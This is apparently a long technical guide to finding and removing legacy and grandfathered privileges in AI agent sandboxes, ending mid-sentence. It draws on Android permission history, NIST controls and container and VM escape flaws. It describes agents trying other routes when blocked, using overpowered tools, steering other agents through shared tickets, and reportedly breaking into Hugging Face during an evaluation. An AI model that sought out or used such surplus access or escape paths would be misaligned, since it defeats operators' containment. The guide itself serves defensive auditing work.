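# Legacy and grandfathered privileges in AI agent sandboxes: finding, judging and removing them

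## How old access stays in an agent's sandbox

AI agents are AI models that use tools, such as a command line, a browser or a company's software, to carry out a task. Operators usually run an agent inside a sandbox, a restricted computing environment where its actions take effect. Containment means keeping those effects within the limits the operators intended, and it depends on the sandbox and everything around it. Most teams assemble the sandbox from operating systems, networks and accounts that are older than the agent, and these parts come with access that somebody granted for another reason, often years before. An auditor has to find that access and judge whether the agent should still have it.

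### What an agent runs on

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The runtime, a program around the model, combines the request, the chat history and the tool descriptions into one text and passes it to the model. The model returns a structured request, such as a call to a weather service. The runtime carries out the call, adds the result to the text and passes everything back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the work is done or the runtime reaches a step limit. The model only produces text, while the runtime and the tools produce every effect on the world, so the agent can reach whatever those programs can reach.

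Those programs run on an operating system, whose core, the kernel, directly controls memory, storage and devices. An ordinary program cannot open a file by itself. It sends the kernel a request, known as a system call, which the kernel performs or refuses. The processor enforces this restriction. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a simple design in which a single bit marks the running program as privileged, and a program can change which memory the others may use only when that bit is on.

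Two common kinds of sandbox are virtual machines and containers. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own memory, storage and connections, and it normally runs its own kernel. A container is a group of ordinary programs to which the host's kernel gives only a restricted view of files, processes and network. Containers start faster and cost less, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel. The agent inside a container can therefore use any old system call that this kernel still accepts, unless somebody has blocked it, and programs have escaped from containers this way.

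A credential is a password, key or token that proves an identity to a system and carries that identity's privileges. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether that party may take a particular action. A key copied into a sandbox will pass authentication whichever program presents it.

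### Least privilege and the confused deputy

A privilege is anything the agent can read, change, run or reach, even if it never does. The standard rule for granting privileges is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces interactions among privileged programs and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. They did not consider the rule absolute, but they saw a violation as a symptom of potential trouble that calls for careful review. An audit can sensibly treat a surplus privilege the same way.

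The rule is hard to apply because one program's privileges can end up serving another party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers using a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, could name a file to receive its optional debugging output. Tymshare's staff later changed the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language. They gave it a licence to write files in its home directory, a system directory, so that it could save those statistics. The same directory held the company's billing file. Somebody learned that file's name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory, so the compiler overwrote the file and Tymshare lost the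 billing information.

Hardy insists that the code for the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff added the licence. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. That makes it a confused deputy, a program that someone can lead into using privileges they lack themselves. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the output.

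The customer in this story could not write to the billing file directly, so a list of the customer's own permissions would have looked harmless. The danger came from indirect reach, meaning what a party can affect through the services it is allowed to use. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same problem using a user called O'Hara. To learn whether O'Hara could ever open a certain file, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, can change the list of people with access, or can change who controls that list.

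Agents bring the problem back and make it worse. Surapani and colleagues observe that the model that chooses an action, the user who wanted the task done, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. The service receives a valid credential but may have no way to check whether the user was entitled to that operation.

### Four ways an agent inherits access

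A designed privilege is one that somebody chose to give this agent for its present task. An inherited privilege comes from an earlier decision made for another purpose, user or system. Some inherited privileges are also grandfathered, meaning that someone introduced a stricter rule but deliberately let existing holders keep their access. Inherited privileges arise in four main ways.

Compatibility is the most defensible reason for keeping old access. Software makers keep old interfaces because their customers' programs depend on them. According to Android Developers' *&lt;uses-sdk&gt;*, when Google replaces part of Android's programming interface, it keeps the old part so that existing apps can still use it, and it changes or removes parts in only a very small number of cases. Hardy's team instead added restrictions to the rules for opening files, and each one broke legitimate programs.

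Access left over from building and debugging has no such defence. Developers open paths into a system to test it, then ship it with those paths still open. In *A Systematic Study of Security Enforcement at Android Inter-Component Boundaries*, Christan (2026) ran 120 evaluations on more than 30 packages from Google and the Android open-source project. Six of the evaluations found debug or test components that other apps could still reach in the finished release. A receiver for testing tools was present in 11 applications. Christan looked where gaps seemed likely, so the figures can't be used to estimate an overall rate, but the software came from the platform's own maker. According to *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026), permissions that Android has deprecated still end up in released apps, partly because development tools do not force developers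 to remove them.

A third source is the trusted-tool exception, a rule that lets a named program, file or service work outside the limits set for the agent. Tymshare's licence for its compiler was an early example. On phones, the Android Open Source Project lets manufacturers grant the default dialling app access to contacts, text messages and the microphone in advance, without prompting the user. Such an exception can be reasonable for the tool on its own, but it becomes a problem when something else can operate the tool, and agents act by operating tools.

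The last source of old access is an identity borrowed from a person or a service. Pirch and colleagues studied agents similar to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run in environments they control, and found that these agents need service keys, account credentials and local files to be useful. Suppose an agent signs in as an employee who has been at a company for ten years. It can use every shared folder and internal system the employee has gained access to in that time, most of which have nothing to do with the task. A service account, which is an identity for software instead of a person, can also accumulate access from each job it does.

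### Grandfathering in Android

Android confines apps in a way comparable to an agent sandbox, and Google has documented its exemptions in unusual detail. Up to version 5.1, anyone installing an app had to accept all the "dangerous" permissions it requested, such as access to the camera or calendar, and Android made no further check. In 2015, Android 6.0 replaced this with runtime permissions, which required apps to request access while running and let users refuse.

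The new rule applied only when the phone ran Android 6.0 or later and the app targeted API level 23, according to Google's *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions* (Lake, 2015). An API level is a whole number that identifies one revision of Android's programming interface, and developers declare the level they are targeting in a file inside the app. If that number is lower than the phone's own level, Android can turn on what Google calls "compatibility behaviors", so that the app works as it did before. An older app on a new phone therefore still received all its permissions at installation (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *Runtime Permission Issues in Android Apps*). Users could revoke the permissions afterwards, which limited the exemption, but only for those who thought to look.

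Google had left two kinds of access in place. Permissions that users had granted on Android 5 stayed in force after an upgrade. This exemption covered a group that could only shrink. The installation rule was far looser because it depended on a target number that each developer chose, so someone could write a new app years after the change and declare an old target. Google states in *Behavior changes*, the Android Developers page on Android 14, that some malicious apps set their target to 22, one below the threshold, to avoid runtime permissions.

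Android 14, released in 2023, eight years after the stricter rule, therefore blocked installation of any app with a target below 23. Google kept a bypass for developers who test old apps, and it let apps already on a phone remain after an upgrade. Android 15 raised the minimum to 24 on the same terms, according to Android Developers' *Behavior changes* for that version. Bayton's *Android minimum target SDK matrix* still lists 24 for Android 16 and 17. Bayton suspects that Google is quietly giving up on an unpopular requirement, which is a plausible guess. Google's app store separately requires much newer targets, but exempts permanently private apps that a single organisation distributes internally.

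New rules follow the same pattern. Android 17 requires apps to obtain permission before they communicate with other devices on the local network, but only if they target Android 17, according to Android Developers' *Behavior changes* for that version. Christan recorded seven security-related changes of this sort on a test phone. Four applied only to apps with the newest target, and three were off for all apps. The policy keeps existing apps working until their developers adapt, and Christan does not call it wrong. Christan's objection is limited to rules that restrain the app making a request, because an attacker can choose the target version number that decides whether such a rule applies. An agent's sandbox would have the same weakness if it exempted older client programs from a check and the agent could set the version number that a client reports.

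### Telling inherited access from flaws and mistakes

Auditors can easily mistake an inherited privilege for a software flaw or a configuration mistake. A software flaw makes a program do something its makers did not intend, and it needs a patch. A configuration mistake is a wrong setting in sound software, and someone needs to correct the setting. With an inherited privilege, the software may work as intended and the setting may be the one somebody chose, but the reason for choosing it no longer applies. No supplier will send a patch for that, so somebody in the organisation has to decide again whether to grant the privilege.

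One old Android case combines a flaw, a mistake and a grandfathered privilege. Android offers apps a function that lets scripts in a web page call the app's own code, and early versions of it had a serious security weakness. Google fixed the weakness in Android 4.2 (API level 17). However, *Scalable Online Vetting of Android Apps for Measuring Declared SDK Versions* (2019) reports that Android still supplies the vulnerable version to apps that use the function and declare a target API level below 17, even on a phone that has the fix.

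An app can get old access through a missing or wrong declaration. *Measuring the Declared SDK Versions and Their Consistency with API Calls* (2017) examined more than 24,000 apps collected from Google's store in July 2015. Around 17% declared no target level or a wrong one, and over 400 had a target so low that attackers could potentially run code in them remotely. Many of the developers presumably never meant to claim an exemption. Under Google's rules, an app with no declared target takes its minimum supported level as the target, and an app with no declared minimum gets level 1, so a developer who leaves out both puts the app under the oldest rules. Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended the reverse, that access should require explicit permission. An omission then leads to a refusal, which people notice quickly.

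An auditor can best classify such a case by what would remove the access. Installing the patch would not, since the phone already has it. Correcting the declared number would protect one app, while ending the exemption would protect all of them. Android 14 ended it for new installations by setting a minimum of 23, well above 17. The case therefore belongs among the grandfathered privileges. The flaw explains how serious the access is, and the wrong number explains how this app came to have it.

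### Why unused access matters more with an agent

Ordinary software uses only the privileges its programmers wrote code to use. A payroll program that can read the engineering department's designs won't read them unless an attacker takes it over. Surplus access could therefore stay in a system for decades without anyone using or finding it. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that errors that open unwanted access paths "will not be noticed during normal use", because normal use does not usually include trying those paths.

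An agent may well try old permissions in normal use. When a call fails, the runtime returns the failure to the model as text, and the model produces another step. If the obvious route to a file is closed, the next call may list a directory, read a settings file or start a different program. This can happen without hostile intent, simply because the agent has a task and its first route is blocked. An auditor can't predict the calls by reading the instructions. Pirch and colleagues point out that the model chooses its tools at runtime, so the same written skill can lead to different calls depending on the context, the model and the task.

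Much inherited access has been protected because finding it took more patience than anyone was likely to have. Saltzer and Schroeder called the effort needed to get around a protection its work factor, to be compared with the attacker's resources. Their example was a four-letter password, which allows 456,976 combinations. That might be enough against a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer trying a million a second would exhaust them in under half a second. An agent that can make hundreds of attempts during a task reduces the effort of finding inherited access. It is hard to say by how much, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned that reliable estimates of how long such a search takes are very difficult to make. But the concern is no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

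A privilege record is the audit entry that shows who granted a privilege, when and why, when anyone last used it and when it expires. If the last use was three years ago, removing the privilege will probably break nothing. But the date is weak evidence that an agent won't use it, because the programs that ran in that time may never have looked for it.

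## Listing every privilege and where it came from

An audit begins with a list of everything the agent can reach, because reviewers can't judge access they don't know about. The usual reference is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards, or controls, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Control CM-8 calls for an inventory that "accurately reflects the system". This is harder than it sounds because most teams start from settings files, which show only the access someone intended to grant.

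NIST wrote these controls for computer systems in general. As of January 2026, it planned to adapt them to AI agents in a separate volume and finish the whole series in 2027 (*Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, 2026). Until then, auditors have to work out for themselves how the general controls apply to an agent.

### What to list, and in what order

The list needs a fixed unit, or two auditors will count the same sandbox differently. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) provides a good one. It describes an agent's effective authority as a set of pairs, each with an operation and a resource. The set includes every pair whose operation the agent can cause, either directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. "Read code in the payments repository" and "change code in the payments repository" are separate pairs, so each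 gets its own line.

The auditor starts with files, because old scripts and settings files often mention addresses and keys, which the auditor notes for the next two steps. The auditor lists every location the agent can read and marks those where the agent can also change files or run programs. The list includes folders shared from the host machine and caches that survive from one task to the next. The image, the saved template from which each new sandbox starts, needs particular care, because a script left in it four years ago has been copied into every sandbox built from it since.

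The next privileges to list are network destinations, meaning every address the sandbox can connect to, including internal ones. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security weaknesses, included *Improper Inventory Management* in its 2023 list for APIs, the interfaces programs use to send each other requests. OWASP suggests asking whether each host is used for production, staging, testing or development, who should have network access to it, and which version of the API it runs. OWASP calls it a "documentation blindspot" when nobody has a clear answer or when there is no plan for retiring an old version.

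Old and new versions of a technology often run side by side for a while. NIST's control CM-7, on least functionality, tells organisations to provide only the capabilities they need, and its first enhancement adds a periodic review of functions, ports, protocols and services. NIST considers that review especially important while an organisation is replacing an older technology, such as when it moves from IPv4 to IPv6, two internet address systems that many networks use together. An auditor who lists only the IPv4 addresses could miss a route that is open over IPv6.

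The third step covers credentials. They may be in files, environment variables or a browser that is still signed in. The runtime may also attach a key to each call without showing it to the model. The auditor records which identity each credential proves, which services accept it and when it expires, but leaves out the secret itself so that someone who reads the inventory can't use the credential.

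Each identity has roles, which are named bundles of privileges. A role name such as "Editor" doesn't show which operations the role allows, so an auditor has to list them. Roles can also come from a group or from a higher level of the organisation. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) found that over 60% of Google Cloud projects had service accounts with overly broad Owner or Editor roles, either attached directly or inherited from the folder or organisation above. An auditor who checks only the project's own settings will miss the inherited roles.

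Tools are the fifth item. The runtime gives the model a list of tools, but each one may offer many operations, and an agent with a command line can also run any program in the sandbox that its account is allowed to start. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub whose user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository. The task requires two read-only tools. If the user signed in with a "classic" GitHub access token that has full repository scope, the assistant has roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work in every repository the user can access.

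Kernel interfaces come last because auditing them takes the most specialised knowledge. The auditor records which system calls the sandbox allows, which devices it exposes, and which kernel settings a program inside it can read or change. For a virtual machine, the list should also include the simulated devices that connect it to its host. There can be hundreds of entries, so the auditor can record them in groups, along with the kernel version and the name of whoever chose the system call filter.

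Later steps often reveal privileges that earlier steps missed. For example, a credential found in the third step may unlock a file store that was not listed in the first. The auditor therefore goes through all six categories again until a complete pass adds nothing new to the list.

### Adding what each service can reach

A hypothetical coding agent runs in a sandbox that can connect to three destinations: a code repository, a package server that supplies ready-made software, and a log server that collects records of each run. The log server passes what it receives to an archive, an alerting service, a dashboard, a ticket system and a backup store. A list of direct connections has three entries, but adding the five systems the agent can affect through the log server brings it to eight.

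What an agent can do through another service depends on the operation as much as the destination. If the log server only forwards text, the agent can add text to the archive but can't read what is there. If the ticket system opens a job whenever it receives a certain kind of record, the agent can also start jobs. Tymshare's customers reached the billing file in a similar way, through a compiler they were allowed to use. In control AC-6(8), NIST warns that when a program runs with higher privileges than its users have, they "may indirectly be provided with greater privileges than assigned".

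Each of the five systems may connect to others, and tracing every connection would eventually cover the whole company. The auditor can reasonably stop at a system that only stores the agent's input, and should record where the tracing stopped and why. Package servers should be checked especially carefully, because a package service had a part in the OpenAI incident of July 2026.

Tracing privileges gets harder when several agents work together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that reviewing permissions one at a time can miss what they do in combination. An agent that can't open sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access to it. It may also influence another agent that has permissions it lacks. Suppose the coding agent can write to the ticket system, and a release agent reads the tickets and can install software on live servers. Neither agent's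 permissions look alarming, but the coding agent could write a ticket that leads the release agent to install something.

Parisel draws the agents as a graph, with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. In both cases, the arrow is drawn only if the span of their combined access reaches a threshold the organisation chooses. To measure the span, Parisel arranges all resources in a tree, with the whole organisation at depth 0. If the smallest unit containing two different resources is at depth D, the distance between them is 2^−(2D+1), multiplied by a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. Two resources that share only the organisation are therefore between 0.5 and 1 apart, while two that share a department at depth 1, but no smaller unit, are between 0.125 and 0.25 apart. For agents that meet through a shared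 resource, the span is the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes the actions of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

Parisel intends this as a cautious screen, and an arrow does not prove that one agent can command another. But the threshold could hide too much for an inventory. The distance does not measure how severe an operation is, so a coding agent and a release agent in the same department would have a short span however much damage the release agent could do. It is safer to list every shared resource and message channel, and to apply a threshold only when ranking them.

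### Filling in the privilege record

Every line of the inventory gets a privilege record. Here are three from the invented coding agent, as they might look in December 2026:

| Privilege | Granted by, and when | Purpose | Last used | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change code in the payments repository | Head of the payments team, September 2026 | The agent's present task | Yesterday | End of December 2026 |
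| Send records to the log server | Platform team, 2021 | Diagnosing failed builds | Today | Never |
| Read an old test database | Unknown, before 2020 | Unknown | No use since the logs began in 2024 | Never |

The payments entry is a designed privilege. The other two are inherited, though the log server at least has a purpose somebody can check. It also helps to note how the auditor confirmed the access, for example by reading a setting or making a harmless test connection.

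An organisation that had always followed NIST's control AC-2 on managing accounts would have many of these answers on file. The control requires it to specify each account's privileges, have named people or roles approve new accounts, and notify the account's manager within a set time when an account is no longer needed. The auditor has to reconstruct the history of older access from change logs, support tickets and long-serving colleagues. An approver's name may not mean much either. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, so approving one is poor evidence that anyone considered the purpose.

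A privilege's date of last use can also mislead, because when several programs share an account, the last use may have been by a different program. The log must connect each use to the agent under review, and preferably to a particular task.

If nobody can name a privilege's owner or purpose, the auditor should write "unknown" rather than guess from the account name. A named person should then take temporary responsibility for the entry, ask the likely users about it and report back by a fixed date. If the search finds nothing, NIST's controls support closing the access. AC-6(7) requires organisations to review periodically whether privileges are still necessary and to take corrective action when they cannot confirm the need. AC-2(3) requires them to disable accounts that no longer belong to anyone or that have been inactive for a set period.

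NIST exempts some rarely used accounts from automatic disabling, such as "accounts of last resort" for when the network is down. If an auditor worries about breaking one of these, removing only the agent's access is easier than disabling the account for everyone. An agent doing routine coding has no obvious need for an emergency account. Deciding whether to keep, narrow or remove each entry can wait until the list is complete.

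Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe how records come to be blank. They deployed agents to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The agents needed machine credentials, but the identity systems had no process for limiting a credential to one agent's function. Broad production service accounts became the default, with permissions far beyond what any single task required. When reviewers examined the access, they found grants with no role justification. The role system was built for human employees with defined job duties and did not fit an agent with a short, bounded task.

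This is one deployment, described by people who worked on it, but the same problem could arise wherever a company gives agents accounts from a system built for staff. It also shows why the record should include the purpose field from the first day. The reviewers could not find a reason for each grant, because apparently nobody had ever decided that this agent should have it. Guda and colleagues point out that such a grant is an audit failure even if no attack follows.

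They also found that an out-of-date policy had remained in the document store the agents consulted, which made the agents demand extra verification from customers who no longer needed it. An inventory listing each file's date and owner might have exposed that document earlier. The deployment also had logs of tool calls that nobody could trace to customer cases. An auditor can use such logs to show that something used a privilege, but not for what purpose.

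### Counting what the agent has, uses and needs

Three sets help to summarise the finished list. G is the set of granted privileges, meaning everything the agent can reach, even if nobody meant to grant it. U is the set it used during a chosen period, and N is the set it needs for its present task. Vertical bars stand for the number of members, so |G| is the number of granted privileges. Two measures follow:

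- use rate = |U| / |G|
- excess = G − N, the privileges that are in G but not in N

Suppose the coding agent has 40 privileges, counting what it can do through the log server, and the auditor examines 90 days of logs.

| | Designed | Inherited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted (G) | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Used in 90 days (U) | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| Needed (N) | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Excess (G − N) | 0 | 23 | 23 |

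The use rate is 18/40, or 45%. The excess is 40 − 17 = 23 privileges, all of them inherited.

In this example, removing every privilege the agent has not used, instead of finding N, would remove 22 privileges. That is close to the right number, but it includes a designed privilege the agent needs for undoing failed releases, which went unused because no release failed in those 90 days. Suppose also that the three inherited privileges the agent needs are among the five it used. A clean-up based on use would then keep the other two, which are unnecessary. The agent used one to search another team's shared folder for documentation that was also in its own repository, and the other to fetch packages from an old server although the current one had them.

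Agents often use access they don't need. Parkinson and colleagues cite tests in 544 scenarios where a lower-privilege tool would have been enough. Six of the 11 agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases. The fact that an agent uses a privilege is therefore weaker evidence that it needs it than it would be for ordinary software, since the model may just have tried something that worked.

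So the auditor has to work out N from the task, with the people responsible for it, and use the logs as a check. If the task needs a privilege that is not in G, someone should grant it openly. If the logs record the use of a privilege that is not in G, the inventory is incomplete, because the agent must have had that privilege to use it.

Neither measure accounts for harm. One excess privilege that lets the agent change the company's payroll could matter more than the other 22 put together. The totals also depend on how entries are counted. Listing each repository separately could turn the 40 entries into several hundred and change the use rate without changing the agent's access. The measures are most useful for tracking one environment over time with the same counting rule.

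### How large the excess usually is

Parkinson and colleagues cite two common figures on excess access: identities in a vendor's study of cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and 99.8% of some 447,000 GitHub workflows had too much privilege. The original studies support both figures, but the studies measured different things.

Parkinson and colleagues cite a Microsoft (2023) post for the 1% figure, which is a use rate in the terms used here. The post announced Microsoft's report on cloud permissions, which draws on more than 500 risk assessments across the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms. Together, these platforms offer over 40,000 permissions.

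Much of the 1% figure for permissions used reflects how broad the roles were. Microsoft classed over half of the identities as "super admins", with access to all permissions and resources. An administrator who has 10,000 permissions and uses 100 of them scores 1%, though those 100 may be all the job requires. Over 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days, and Microsoft does not explain whether these idle identities count towards the 1%. The report's closest match to an agent is a workload identity, which belongs to a program, container or script. Workload identities used less than 5% of their permissions, and over 80% were inactive.

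Microsoft also sold a product for finding and removing unused permissions, which the report recommends. The organisations assessed were apparently not a random sample. The general finding that organisations grant far more permissions than they use is believable, but the 1% figure is too precise to apply to another company.

A GitHub workflow is a series of automatic steps, such as building and testing a program, that runs when something happens in a code repository. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) covers 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories and reports that 99.8% of the workflows could both read and write to the repository. According to the paper, read access is enough, because such automation mostly has to read code and publish the results, and should not be able to change the code.

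This figure is the share of workflows with at least one surplus privilege, so the invented coding agent would count once for all 23 of its surplus privileges. Some workflows have a legitimate reason to change files, so the true share may be a little lower. The excess arose because GitHub gave every workflow write access by default, even when only a comment had triggered it, and hardly anyone changed the setting. GitLab, a competing service, did not by default give workflows write access to the code it hosted.

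Neither study measured AI agents, so neither can be used to estimate the excess privileges in a sandbox. But they suggest looking first at broad roles and default settings, which accounted for much of the excess. A single change to either can remove many entries.

### When the inventory copies the settings

The most common way to produce a bad inventory is to copy the configuration files into a spreadsheet. The result omits any privilege the files don't mention, even though it looks complete and matches the documentation. Parkinson and colleagues call this the gap between declared and effective authority, and they list it among the things a working version of their proposal would have to measure.

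In an example from OWASP, a social network limits how often anyone can guess a password-reset code. A separate component in front of the official host enforces the limit, rather than the API itself. A researcher then finds a beta host that runs the same API without that component, so guesses there are unlimited. An inventory copied from the official host's settings would miss this problem even if every setting were correct.

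Automatic scanners are less useful than their tidy reports make them appear. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) compared several on the same 596 workflows. The scanners interpreted security weaknesses differently and reported significantly different kinds and numbers of problems. Even when a scanner finds nothing, the auditor still needs to know which weaknesses it checks for.

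The remedy is to make a second list from inside the sandbox, under the agent's identity. The auditor checks which files the agent can open, which addresses respond and which operations each credential permits, using harmless tests that the owners of those systems have agreed to. If possible, the auditor should be someone who did not build the sandbox. NIST's control AC-5 recommends a similar separation, in which the staff who administer access do not also administer the audit.

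Any privilege that turns up only in the tests goes on the inventory with its origin marked as unknown. One that appears only in the settings should also stay on the inventory, because the service it refers to may have been off when the tests ran. NIST notes that virtual machines are hard to track because they are not visible on the network when not in use. A backup server that runs for an hour each night will not respond to a test at noon, but an agent working overnight could reach it.

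Even an accurate list goes out of date quickly. NIST recommends updating the inventory whenever someone installs, removes or updates a component. For an agent, those components have to include ones outside the sandbox. If the platform team sets the log server to forward records to a sixth system, the agent can reach nine destinations instead of eight, even though nobody has changed the sandbox's settings.

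## Old system interfaces: what the history of escapes shows

Kernel interfaces and simulated devices are hard to judge even after an auditor has listed them, because most have never caused trouble. Published advisories offer some guidance by describing escapes, in which a program got out of its sandbox, and privilege escalations, in which a program gained more privileges than its account had. Many of the flaws behind them were in features that a few people still needed but everyone received by default. Others were in code that was new or constantly used, so an auditor can't rank interfaces by age alone. Advisories identify each flaw by a CVE number, which includes a year.

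### A floppy controller in every virtual machine

QEMU is an open-source program that simulates computer hardware for virtual machines. In 2004 its developers added a floppy disk controller, the component that operates a floppy drive. Eleven years later, Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike found a flaw in it, CVE-2015-3456, known as VENOM. Red Hat, a company that distributes Linux, wrote in its advisory *VENOM* that an administrator inside a virtual machine could use the flaw to crash that machine, or potentially to run code on the host with the privileges of the QEMU process.

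QEMU set up a floppy disk controller in every virtual machine of the common x86 type, though few of them probably needed a floppy drive, and administrators could not remove or disable the controller. It remained a default because people still used it occasionally, according to Help Net Security's *11-year-old VM escape bug opens host machines to compromise*. eWeek's *VENOM Driver Flaw Puts Cloud Services, Virtualized Servers at Risk* reported that many platforms kept the controller even after an administrator had disabled the drive. In those cases, an inventory copied from the settings would have shown no floppy drive and missed the controller.

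A patch fixed the flaw, but it took effect only after administrators powered each virtual machine off and started it again. A machine that was only rebooted kept using the old copy of QEMU. Red Hat knew of no working exploit at the time and noted that existing restrictions on the QEMU process might limit the damage.

Amazon's cloud business released Firecracker in 2018 to run short jobs in small virtual machines. One aim was to drop the legacy devices that older products offered, according to *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020). The hosting company Northflank lists five simulated devices in Firecracker: a network card, a disk, a channel to the host, a serial console and a minimal keyboard controller. According to the project's description on the software index Lib.rs, leaving out unnecessary devices saves memory and reduces the attack surface, meaning the code an attacker can reach.

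Even Firecracker could not drop every old device. Unixism's *How AWS Firecracker Works* (2019) also lists an interrupt controller and an interval timer, both of old designs, which Linux expects to find on x86 machines. KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines, simulates these two, which is presumably why they are missing from the count of five. An auditor should therefore check which program simulates each device as well as how many there are. QEMU has since added its own minimal machine type, modelled on Firecracker. According to QEMU's *‘microvm’ virtual platform (microvm)*, the old timer and serial port are optional on it.

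A short device list does not protect against flaws in KVM itself, which Firecracker also uses. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* (2026) lists Januscape, a KVM escape flaw from July 2026.

### Root inside a container

Linux identifies accounts by number, and number 0 is root, the administrator account, which can do almost anything on the machine. Programs in containers often run as root because that makes it easy to install software. The danger depends on whether account 0 in the container is also account 0 on the host.

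*Runtimes And the Curse of the Privileged Container* (2019), by a maintainer of the container software LXC, calls a container "privileged" when its root user is the same as the host's root user. The kernel still withholds some of root's powers from such a container, and security filters block other actions. But a program that gets past those restrictions has root access to the host.

A user namespace changes this by giving the container its own set of account numbers. For example, the kernel might translate numbers 0 to 99,999 in the container into 100,000 to 199,999 on the host. Root in the container is then account 100,000 on the host, which has no special powers there. A program that escapes through a flaw in the container software gets only that account's access, and it would need a second flaw, in the kernel, to become root. But if the kernel maps number 0 to 0, the container is privileged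 again, even if the other 99,999 numbers map to high ones.

By this definition, Docker's containers were privileged by default in 2019. Many people thought otherwise because they had not switched on Docker's option named "privileged". That option also lets the container keep powers Docker would normally take away. An auditor who searches only for the option will miss ordinary containers whose root account is also root on the host.

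LXC's maintainers consider privileged containers unsafe for untrusted programs. They knew of several ways to escape, including some they could not block without making the average container unusable, and they generally stopped treating new escapes as security flaws. A container with working filters still seems to provide some isolation, since such filters have stopped at least one serious escape. But the maintainers have good reason not to rely on filters alone when the program inside is an agent whose commands nobody can predict.

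User namespaces also add risk. If the system lets ordinary users create them, any user can act as root inside a new namespace and reach kernel code that once only administrators could use. Any user can then exploit a flaw in that code.

### Two Linux flaws from 2022

CVE-2022-0185 was a flaw of that kind. Linux developers had introduced a new interface for setting up file systems, called Filesystem Context. For file systems that did not support it, the kernel fell back on a function that handled settings the old way. That function checked the length of the settings incorrectly, which let a local user gain higher privileges. According to GCVE's *tid-207*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, the user needed administrator powers within a namespace. On systems that let ordinary users create user namespaces, any local user could obtain those powers.

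The faulty function was part of the new interface but existed only to support old file systems. A patch corrected the length check. Ordinary users already could not reach the flaw on systems that reserved user namespaces for administrators. In August 2024, two and a half years after the CVE record appeared, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to have exploited.

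CVE-2022-0492 was a flaw in control groups, which containers depend on to limit how much memory and processor time a set of programs can use. The first version of control groups has a feature called the release agent, which lets an administrator name a program for the kernel to run when a group becomes empty. The kernel runs that program with full privileges on the host, but it did not properly check who had named the program. Under certain conditions, a program in a container could use the feature to escape.

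The flaw affected kernels from version 2.6.24, released in 2008, until the fixes of early 2022, according to GCVE (2022). A second generation of control groups, without the release agent, had been available since 2016. Linux kept the first generation because existing software relied on it.

Many containers were safe before the patch. Red Hat's *CVE-2022-0492* states that the default SELinux rules on OpenShift, its container platform, blocked the escape. SELinux restricts programs whatever account they use. The security company Sysdig reports that AppArmor, a similar system, and seccomp, which filters system calls, also protected containers. Docker's "privileged" option turns off its usual seccomp and AppArmor restrictions, so a container started with it lost those protections.

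CISA added this flaw to its catalogue on 2 June 2026, more than four years after the fix, and gave US agencies three days to deal with it. A host that runs agents may still lack the 2022 kernel patch if it was set up from an older image.

### The cryptography interface that became Copy Fail

In 2010, Linux gained an interface called AF_ALG, which lets ordinary programs ask the kernel to perform encryption and related calculations. Its developers wanted to give programs access to special encryption hardware. Few systems benefited, and the interface also exposed all the kernel's software algorithms, which programs could have run themselves. *User Space Interface*, in the Linux kernel documentation, now describes AF_ALG as insecure and reports that most kernel developers consider it a mistake. They keep it only for backwards compatibility. The documentation lists 17 examples of flaws in AF_ALG,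 with CVE numbers from 2011 to 2026.

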